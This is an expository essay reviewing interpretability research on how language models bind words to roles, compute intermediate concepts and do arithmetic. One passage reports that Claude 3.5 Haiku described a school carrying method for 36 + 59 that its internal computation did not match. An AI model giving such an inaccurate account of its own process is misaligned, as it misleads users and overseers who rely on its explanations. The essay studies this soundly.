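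The model used all three mechanisms, in proportions that depended on the list. With 20 pairs, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, many of the errors landed on neighbouring positions, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. A simulation combining all three agreed 95 per cent with the model's next-token probabilities, and nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters had a similar mixture. These results make the simple account from 2023 look like a special case. The label "the second one mentioned" works in a list of two, but it is unrelated to loving jam and becomes less precise in long lists.

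### A grid of people and relations

In most texts, a person has more than one attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages in which, for example, Sean hails from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. A model has to encode both whose city Berlin is and whether it is a birthplace or a current home. Dai et al. numbered the people and the relations in the order they appear in the text, so Berlin belongs to person 2 and relation 2.

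In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, a few directions were enough to predict both numbers from the state at a city's name. The researchers plotted these states along the two main directions and found a rough grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. They then moved the state for a city such as Berlin around the grid and asked the model to complete an analogy ("like Sean to Perm, Jose to"). Berlin's score was highest when its state was in its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing the states along the grid's directions lowered accuracy sharply, while the same disturbance along random directions had little effect. Shifting the example city's state from one relation to the next moved the model's answer towards the corresponding city.

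The grid reflects more than the order of words. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the order in which later people's attributes appeared, the grid kept its shape. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", were also close together, and far from "hates being". But the grid's position varies with the subject of the text. Directions learned from one kind of text often predicted the numbers poorly in another until the researchers shifted the states by a suitable vector.

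Dai and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal state merely reflects which words tend to occur together. In one text, the CEO lives in Canada, the nurse lives in Singapore and the person living in Canada is female, so the stereotype would connect "female" with the wrong person, the nurse. They used the model's state at "female" to predict which person the word described. The predictions were right 94 per cent of the time when the text went against the stereotype and 95 per cent when it agreed with it. If the state merely reflected word co-occurrence, the stereotype should have made a large difference. For this result, however, they used only a probe and did not intervene to test whether the model uses the information. They also note that their texts are synthetic and that models may bind attributes in other ways.

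### Learning to follow a chain

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how variable binding develops by training a small transformer from scratch on 450,000 short programs. A program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j among other assignments, and the network has to give the value of w. To do this, it has to follow the chain from w to j to k to 2 and ignore all other lines.

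For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent when the network began picking the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains tended to start early in the program. Much later, accuracy rose again and ended above 99.9 per cent. By then the network had learned to pass a value along the chain, from one line to the next, in successive layers.

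Wu and colleagues found that the final network encoded values and variable names in separate parts of the residual stream. Swapping only the part for values between two programs had the intended effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87 per cent of the time. They compare this to a computer's addressable memory, in which a program looks up a value by its address. The same attention head helped with two different steps of the chain, as one would expect of a reusable procedure.

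The final network still used the shortcut, however. Whenever the answer was in the first line, its first layers sent that number straight to the end of the program, and the general mechanism overrode this when the shortcut was wrong. A test score of 99.9 per cent would not have shown that the network answered some questions by a cruder method. The test programs also had chains of one to four steps, like those in training, so the score doesn't show whether the network could follow a chain of five.

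### Subjects and agents

In most of these experiments, a model could succeed by tracking grammar or order without representing who acted on whom. The spy is the subject of both "The spy helped the poet" and "The spy was helped by the poet", but the spy gives help in the first and receives it in the second. Linguists call the one who acts the agent and the one acted upon the patient.

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared "The lawyer saved the author" with two other sentences. "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event, and "The author saved the lawyer" reverses it. In BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, the overall state for the original sentence was closer to the state for the reversed event than to the state for the same event in the passive. People rated the passive sentence as more similar to the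 original. A second experiment used twelve constructions, such as "It was the milk that the man gave the woman", and tested whether classifiers could use the models' states to tell if two sentences had the same agent and patient. Most classifiers were right less than 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

This is evidence against the idea that training on text alone makes roles as prominent in a model's states as they are in human judgements. It is weaker evidence that the models lack the information. Similarity between whole states depends mostly on the largest differences, but later layers may rely on small ones. The main tests also took each sentence's state from a single token, which can miss structure spread over many tokens, as it is in GPT-OSS. When Denning and colleagues looked at attention instead, they found several heads in BERT that tracked roles. A classifier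 using the best head was right 79 per cent of the time, and in most constructions the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient. They did not intervene on this head, so it is unknown whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

The findings on GPT-OSS have the same limitation. A model can turn an active sentence into a passive one using only grammar, by moving the object to the front and changing the verb. The evidence that language models bind words to grammatical positions is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they bind participants to their roles in an event.

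### Symbols or an approximation

McCoy and colleagues reject both sides of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. They hold that networks have approximate symbolic structure and would become true symbol systems only in some ideal limit. Smolensky proposed this position, called limitivism, in 1988. A symbol system treats a symbol exactly the same way every time, but McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS failed about one time in ten.

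That failure rate is not strong support for limitivism. An edit can fail because the model's structure is inexact, but also because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or estimated the vectors poorly. The states at full stops provide better evidence. The network that reconstructed complex sentences from GPT-OSS's middle layer got 71 per cent of them completely right from the model's own states and 96 per cent from the formula's versions, although it had trained only on the originals. McCoy and colleagues infer that the originals contain a noisy version of the structure that the formula expresses cleanly. This is plausible, but what is noise for reconstructing a sentence might help GPT-OSS with something else, such as predicting what comes next. They themselves suggest that departures from exact symbols could help a network deal with the irregular parts of language.

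McCoy and colleagues report that all the major proposals for encoding symbolic structure in vectors are special cases of their formula, given suitable choices of W and the other vectors. Even an added label, like the ones for Alice and Bob, is a special case when a state holds only one pair. (If the filler and role vectors each include an extra 1, their product contains each of the original vectors separately, and W can add them.) So the results support the broad claim that models encode items and roles as separable parts and combine them in a regular way, but they don't show which encoding the models use.

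They don't establish the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma either. A classical symbol system has structured states and rules that operate on those states according to their structure. McCoy and colleagues describe the states but don't show how GPT-OSS produces them or what later layers do with them. The programs experiment did trace, step by step, how a network used its bindings, but that network did only one task and kept its shortcut.

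Whether we call such states symbols matters less for the dispute about understanding. If a model only added up word meanings, nobody could move an adjective from one noun to another inside it and get the appropriate sentence out. That explanation is therefore no longer credible for the models and tasks in these experiments. The models could still be using a patchwork of heuristics, because heuristics can operate on correctly bound roles as easily as general principles can.

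### New words and new structures

If models bind words to roles so regularly, they should handle new combinations well. Researchers test this by training networks on artificial data that leaves some combinations out. In one test, "hedgehog" appeared in training only as a subject, and networks often made mistakes when it later appeared as an object. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers now score almost perfectly on such lexical tests, which put familiar words into familiar structures. The same type of network failed almost completely on structural tests. For example, a network that had seen prepositional phrases attached only to objects ("saw the cat on the mat") could not handle one attached to a subject ("the cat on the mat saw").

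Later researchers attributed part of this failure to the benchmark. Its correct outputs contained accidental regularities, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sequence, and networks learned these instead of the intended rule. The networks improved significantly after researchers removed these regularities without changing the meanings. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni instead trained a transformer on many small invented languages so that it would learn to infer a new language's rules from a few examples. It matched human accuracy on new instructions and made some of the same mistakes as people. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations, including instructions with more repetitions than appeared in its training data.

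These tests used networks trained specifically for them, so they don't set a limit on what large language models can do. Large models are hard to test in the same way, because their training text contains nearly every construction. But the failures show that a transformer can learn a task well without learning the structure behind it. They also raise the question of how a model could have regular internal codes and still fail in this way.

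McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop regular codes only for combinations it has seen. They give the example of word2vec, an older system that stores one vector for each word. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is supposed to be close to the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, the system would have had no sensible vector for it, however orderly the others were. Researchers may therefore be able to extend a pattern to a new case even when the network cannot.

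The same caution applies to their test with unfamiliar pairs. They withheld "scientist" as a subject from the formula, but GPT-OSS had almost certainly been trained on many sentences about what scientists did. The formula's success shows that the model's codes for familiar combinations follow a common pattern. To test whether a model can also form the right code for a new structure, researchers would have to withhold that structure from the model's training and then examine its states.

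## Does a model pass through intermediate concepts on its way to an answer?

A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" could be using two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have learned from its training text that "Austin" is a good answer when "Dallas" and "capital" occur together, which would require no information about Texas.

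Going through Texas takes fewer links when a model has many questions to answer. Suppose it has to answer ten questions about the state that each of 1,000 American cities is in, such as what the state's capital is or who its governor is. Storing every answer separately would take 10,000 links. Going through the state takes 1,000 links from cities to states and 500 from the 50 states to their answers. A model that does this can answer all ten questions about a new city once it learns which state the city is in. If understanding means grasping connections or deriving many conclusions from a few facts, this model has a better claim to it than one that stores every answer separately.

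Questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city have the form g(f(x)), where f takes a city to its state and g takes a state to its capital. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model computed the intermediate result f(x), so researchers have to look for it inside the model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew an attribution graph for this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku and grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital city. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together promote "Austin".

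The graph describes a more readable approximation of Haiku, so the researchers also intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly changed the Texas features. Haiku therefore seems to identify the state separately from working out what the question asks about it.

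The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this answer. The later part of the computation apparently takes a state as input and returns its capital, whichever city the prompt mentions. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some of these needed a stronger intervention.

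Haiku also has a shortcut, since the graph contains direct positive connections from the Dallas features to "Austin" that skip Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning coexist in this example. The swap shows that the route through the state can override the shortcut. It doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers suppressed features by pushing their activations below zero, which never happens in normal operation.

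The intermediate step has also been found without a transcoder, which could have introduced the step itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the same kind of question through the individual MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without training a second network. It identified small sets of neurons that carry out particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and showed that steering these neurons can change the model's output. The route through the state is therefore not limited to one company's model or one method of finding features.

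However, each graph covers only a single prompt. In a multi-lab review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors compare attribution graphs to "execution traces", records of what a program did on one run. A graph can show the steps that led to "Austin" but doesn't directly show how a model stores facts in general.

### A diagnosis the prompt never mentions

The earlier example of the pregnant woman with high blood pressure used invented probabilities, but the case comes from the same study of Haiku. In the original prompt, she also has nausea and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, Haiku gave the highest probability to "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both of which are signs of preeclampsia.

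The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, but features for the disease were active. Some of these features respond most strongly to the word, and others to the disease's symptoms or to any discussion of it. Their strongest input by far came from the pregnancy features, followed by the blood pressure features, which makes sense for a pregnancy-related disease that involves high blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for visual problems and proteinuria.

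Haiku also had active features for rival diagnoses, mainly disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for other preeclampsia symptoms switched off, and Haiku's top suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival disorders. We would expect this change if the rival diagnoses now determined the answer, whereas simply damaging the model could have changed its answer to almost anything. To confirm that the rival diagnoses were responsible, researchers would have to suppress both their features and the preeclampsia features, then check whether "decreased appetite" also disappears.

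Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this is a textbook case with one obvious diagnosis, and their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The result was less clear for a prompt about a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, a good question because it helps to distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. Haiku's features for heart failure received input from the man's symptoms, as they should. But its features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any symptom in the prompt, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Haiku was weighing the two diagnoses against each other. Haiku did write in its explanation that the answer would change the diagnostic approach, but a good question with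 a sensible explanation isn't enough to show that the process behind them was sensible.

### When the intermediate step is missing

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate results in 18 two-step tasks. One task goes from a song to its artist and then to the artist's year of birth, so "Heartbreak Hotel" leads to Elvis Presley and then to 1935. Others go from a landmark to its country and then to the capital, from an English word to its opposite and then to a Spanish translation, or from a number x to x + 10 and then to twice that sum. The prompts gave ten examples of inputs and final answers but didn't describe the steps, so that the wording wouldn't push a model towards one way of solving the task.

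A model could recall both facts and still fail to combine them. On examples where Llama 3 3B got each step right on its own, it still got the combination wrong between 20 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Across four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent in the largest. It was 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 18 per cent for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which reasons in text before it answers.

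To see what happened in the successful cases, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's last matrix, the one that produces the logits, to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. This shows which words would rank highest if the computation stopped there. For each layer, they recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate result, which is 1 if it is the top word, 1/2 if it is second, and so on.

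This revealed two patterns. In the compositional pattern, the intermediate result becomes prominent before the answer. For the Spanish task, the English opposite appeared first and its translation later. In the direct pattern, the answer appears without any detectable intermediate result. Llama gave the birth years of film directors this way, with no sign of the director's name. In 82 per cent of examples, the highest reciprocal rank of the intermediate result was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most examples clearly fit one pattern. The form of the task did not determine the pattern, since adding 10 and doubling looked different from adding 100 and doubling.

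The best predictor was a simple geometric property of the task. Let e(x) be the vector with which the input enters the model, and u(y) the vector that the last matrix uses to score the answer y. The researchers looked for a single vector v that would work for the whole task:

e(x) + v ≈ u(g(f(x))).

Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated the shift v from 100 examples and measured how closely it fitted the rest. The better it fitted a task, the weaker the evidence of an intermediate result (r² = 0.65 across tasks, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). They suggest that a model computes an answer in steps when its training has not given it a good direct mapping.

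That is plausible, but the correlation rests on only 12 tasks, and it fell to 0.30 when they used a different method to read the intermediate results. The measure of fit may also favour tasks with similar answers. Directors' birth years mostly begin with "19", so their vectors may lie close together, and a shift that lands among them would score well without picking out the right year.

The direct pattern is also ambiguous, because the logit lens finds an intermediate result only if the model stores it in roughly the format it uses for output. Llama could have represented the director in some other way. Interventions partly supported the distinction. When the researchers took a state containing one word's opposite from the German version of the task and copied it into the Spanish version, the score of the opposite's Spanish translation rose. A similar transfer between the two arithmetic tasks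 mostly raised the score of the other prompt's final answer, which is weak evidence about whether the model used the intermediate number.

Whether the model used intermediate steps was only weakly related to its accuracy. Using them should matter more for unfamiliar combinations, for which the model can't have learned a direct mapping. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional mechanism to generalise better, but they did not test this.

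### Words the model doesn't write

A more sensitive way of reading intermediate results appeared in July 2026, in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same format. The new method, the Jacobian lens, instead measures how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer affects the stream at the end of the model. If h is the stream, ℓ the layer and t the token, it computes the average

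J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

over 1,000 prompts, for t′ equal to t and for all later tokens. Multiplying J by the model's last matrix gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. A state that points along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The researchers call the states that they can build from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

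When given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the state's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the state unchanged. For example, a state with a strength of 3 along "spider" and 0 along "ant" would then have 0 and 3. The answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps made the answer that fitted the new concept the model's first choice 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

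Swapping "spider" for "ant" might change the answer only because the "spider" direction already contains some of the direction for "8", and the "ant" direction some of the direction for "6". The swap between Texas and California could work the same way. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers directly. If the intermediate swap worked only by bringing in part of the new answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

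A model can also hold intermediate results while it writes about something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though the copied text showed no sign of the calculation.

The swaps also test whether one representation can serve many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent as expected. This is the efficient arrangement described at the start, in which many facts are attached to one concept. But over a wider range of countries, months, animals and numbers, the same procedure succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was made at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Many of the failures occurred where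 the lens had detected little of the original concept before the swap, so the model may have stored it in a form the lens doesn't detect.

To find out which tasks depend on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Multiple-choice questions and judgements about whether a text was positive or negative were almost unaffected. The model also became much worse at answering trivia questions without a list of options, so the damage was not limited to questions that take several steps. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, so written steps seem to partly replace the J-space.

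An intermediate concept can also be present without affecting the answer. When Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to continue the passage or name a famous author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

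The lens has a built-in bias towards concepts that a single token can name. A technical term that takes several tokens may not show up, and neither will anything the model represents but has no word for. The lens is therefore better at confirming that a model used an intermediate concept than at showing that the model used none.

### A stored link or a reason

In the Dallas example, the intermediate step captures why the answer is correct. Austin is the answer because Dallas is in Texas, and if Dallas were in California, the answer would be Sacramento. Haiku's internal states depend on one another in the same way, which is what we would look for if understanding is like a map of dependencies, as Grimm suggests. This is evidence that Haiku understands a small thing, what makes Austin the answer. It doesn't show that Haiku understands why Texans chose Austin as their capital, which the question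 didn't require.

Medicine requires more than linking a disease to its symptoms. A doctor who asks a woman with suspected preeclampsia about her vision may know that the disease damages blood vessels, which can affect the brain and eyes. Haiku's graph has a link from the disease to the symptom but nothing that represents why the disease causes it. The link may reflect only which words tend to appear in the same texts, and suppressing the disease features cannot rule that out.

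Queloz and Beckmann similarly think the graph can justify only "local" trust in Haiku, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case, because the links are specific to their content. A model could have good links for preeclampsia and poor ones for heart disease.

Finding more intermediate features would not be enough to show whether a model knows why two concepts are linked. If researchers found a feature for damaged blood vessels between preeclampsia and vision, the two new links could also be stored facts. A doctor's explanations also eventually reach facts that the doctor can't explain further. A better test would use a case for which the model cannot have a stored link. Researchers could describe an invented disease that resembles preeclampsia but leaves blood vessels unharmed, and check whether the model stops predicting vision problems. If it does, and if suppressing the blood-vessel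 feature makes it treat the two diseases alike, then the model is using the reason for the link and not only the link itself.

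## When a model adds, does it follow a rule or combine shortcuts?

A model that understands why an answer is right should also be able to answer questions it cannot have memorized. Such questions are hard to find in medicine but easy to create in arithmetic. A researcher can train a small network on some sums and then examine how it answers the rest. Everyone also agrees on the right answers and the rule behind them.

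### The network that generalised late

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. The networks soon got all their training examples right but did badly on unseen ones, as if they had only memorised. Long afterwards, accuracy on the unseen examples often rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a researcher discovered it by accident after leaving a network training over a holiday and returning to find that it could solve new problems.

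In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. Its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 60 and 70 make 17. The network, a transformer with a single layer, trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly got all of these right, but it took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right too. A table of stored answers could not have done this, because it would have had no entries for those other pairs.

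### Adding by turning

The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. A clock with 12 hours is a convenient small example. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network doesn't store the angle itself but its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. For 8 these are −0.5 and −0.87, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5. Adding the coordinates would not add the angles. Two identities from school trigonometry do, where w is the angle for one step:

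cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 8 and 5, the first line gives 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87 and the second gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of the point at 30 degrees, or one o'clock, which is five hours after eight. The wrap-around needs no extra step because turning past the top of a circle leads back to its start.

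The result depends entirely on the products. Averaged over all values of b, cos(wb) and sin(wb) are both zero, so neither number has a separate effect on the result, and interaction accounts for the whole signal in the ANOVA formula.

The network still has to turn the coordinates back into a number. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct and smaller otherwise. Once the coordinates of a + b are available, this score is a weighted sum of them, which the output matrices can compute. But with 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers are about 3 degrees apart and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, so a little noise would be enough to make the network choose the wrong answer.

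Several circles that turn at different speeds solve this problem. At frequency k, adding 1 moves the angle by k × 360/113 degrees. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the total score across these frequencies for three candidate answers, with each frequency weighted equally for simplicity.

| Frequency | Angle per step | Correct answer | Answer 1 too high | Answer 50 too high |
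|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6° | 1 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 35 | 111.5° | 1 | −0.37 | −1.00 |
| 41 | 130.6° | 1 | −0.65 | 0.63 |
| 42 | 133.8° | 1 | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| 52 | 165.7° | 1 | −0.97 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 5 | −1.97 | 0.11 |

Frequency 52 separates neighbouring answers very well, but it hardly distinguishes the correct answer from one that is 50 too high. The other frequencies make that distinction. The waves at all five frequencies peak together only at the correct answer, where they reinforce one another.

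The evidence that the network works this way is unusually complete. Nanda and colleagues found the products in the MLP layer's activations. For frequency 14, one direction was close to 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). Five cosine terms explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the real scores with those terms slightly improved its predictions. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies, but did not fall when they removed all the others.

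Once they knew the algorithm, they could track its development during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. The circuit for adding angles formed gradually. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, when a penalty on large weights had begun to remove the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes those answers as noise that hampers the general algorithm until then. For a time, the network contained much of a general method for addition but still failed on new sums, so someone judging it by its test score would have concluded that it had only memorised answers.

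### Other ways to the same sums

Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some small transformers do this task with a different algorithm, which they named Pizza to distinguish it from the Clock algorithm just described. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) mentions a later analysis of Pizza, in which the MLP starts from the cosine of half the combined angle and uses a form of numerical integration to get to the full angle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the mechanism a network develops can depend on its training settings, but proposes a more abstract algorithm that all of the mechanisms share. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures also generalised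 late and used the same trigonometric identities.

A mechanism that looks like a jumble may be a simple rule that no one has yet described in the right terms. Small networks also learn to multiply with a remainder, for example, but their internal states seemed to use nearly every frequency, with no interpretable pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the wrong choice of coordinates. With remainders after division by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 5 is the remainder of 3⁵ and 4 is the remainder of 3⁴. Multiplying 5 by 4 means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹, whose remainder is 6. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a few frequencies again explained most of the network's states, because the network was multiplying by adding exponents on a circle.

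### Neurons with narrow specialities

All these networks were trained on only one task. A language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums appear in its training text, alongside everything else it has to predict. That text probably includes many of the sums of two small numbers, so correct answers to those sums don't rule out memorisation.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models do arithmetic, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and from layer 16 onwards the MLP layers there produce the answer. Only about 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each of these layers are necessary for a good result. Many of these neurons are narrowly specialised. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and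 it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Each neuron raises the scores of many wrong answers along with the right one, but all the neurons that apply to 226 − 68 slightly raise the score of 158, and these increases add up.

The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into types like these. They then switched off one type at a time and tested the model on problems it had solved. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average where the type applied, and by less where it didn't. Switching off neurons of several types that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more. They concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The phrase is close to the "bag of tricks" in Ned Block's hybrid machine.

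Its mistakes fit that description. When Llama got a problem wrong, as many neurons should have helped as when it got one right, if not more. But they gave the correct answer slightly less total support, because a neuron sometimes stays inactive on a problem it should respond to, or supports the correct answer only weakly. In Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published versions from different stages of training, the heuristics built up gradually from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well. The researchers found no sign of a late change of method like the one in the small networks.

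### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that all three use a form of the Clock algorithm. They found that part of a model's internal state for a number from 0 to 99 grows steadily with the number, while other parts go round in circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase, on which each number has a height and a direction.

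To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with one of its numbers changed, then replaced the state for that number with the one their formula predicts for the original number. This restored 86 per cent as much as the real state does, compared with 37 per cent for a polynomial with the same number of terms. At the last token, the state fitted a helix for a + b, built mainly by the MLPs in layers 14 to 18. Later layers turned it into the answer.

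However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the crucial computation. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines as the small network does. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models. For some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix captured less of what GPT-J uses than a general-purpose summary of the same size did, so GPT-J probably also represents numbers in other ways.

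The two papers can both be right, because they describe different levels of the same machinery. Suppose that a neuron is active whenever a sum ends in 4. Nikankin and colleagues would class it as a heuristic for certain results, but it also responds to one direction on the circle with period 10. If a group of such neurons covers the whole circle, the group adds on the circle even though each neuron works like a shortcut. To find out whether the neurons form such groups, researchers have to examine how their outputs combine.

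### 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two kinds of shortcut when it adds two-digit numbers. Lindsey and colleagues drew its attribution graph for 36 + 59 and labelled the features by checking which of 10,000 sums activated them. On one path, which deals only with rough size, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. On another, which deals only with last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

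The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph for the prompt in which Haiku answered 95 contained the same two paths as before. Nothing in that graph resembles the method Haiku described, but such graphs are incomplete, so it can't rule out that carrying took place somewhere.

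Lindsey and colleagues plausibly attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, and it learned to do them through a process that selected whatever produced the right digits. Its explanation correctly shows why 36 + 59 is 95 but doesn't describe how Haiku got the answer. If understanding includes being able to state one's reasons, as Linda Zagzebski holds, this counts against Haiku.

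The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is more impressive in texts that don't ask for a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a list of citations where Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that adds a 9 and a 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. Unlike a pocket calculator, Haiku can apply addition when the next number in a text depends on a sum.

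Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step instead of giving it as the answer. Given (4 + 5) × 3, its features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also feed into features that use 9 as a step towards 27. Other features respond to the form of the expression and favour the route to 27.

### Six months after August

Llama 3.1 8B reuses addition even for questions about months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it works out "six months after August" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Earlier research had found that the model's internal states for the months lie on a circle, with December next to January, but the model doesn't get the answer by turning halfway round this circle, much as the small network would.

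They compared four tasks: months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums of two numbers up to 100. For each task, they trained a search procedure to find a small part of the residual stream that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. To check the result, they copied this part from one prompt to another. If the part from "two months after April" carries the month, then putting it into "six months after August" should make the model answer October, which is six months after April.

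In the three calendar tasks, the last token's state just before the layer 18 MLP held the starting point and the number of steps in separate parts, and swapping either one had the predicted effect at least 93 per cent of the time. Just after this MLP, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but swapping the result worked 85 per cent of the time for months and at least 94 per cent in the other tasks. So the model apparently combines its two inputs in this layer. The same model also reached the answer to the three-month problem described earlier at this depth.

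Feucht and colleagues easily found the circle of months at the word "August" in nearly every layer. At the last token, where the calculation takes place, they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the result had appeared.

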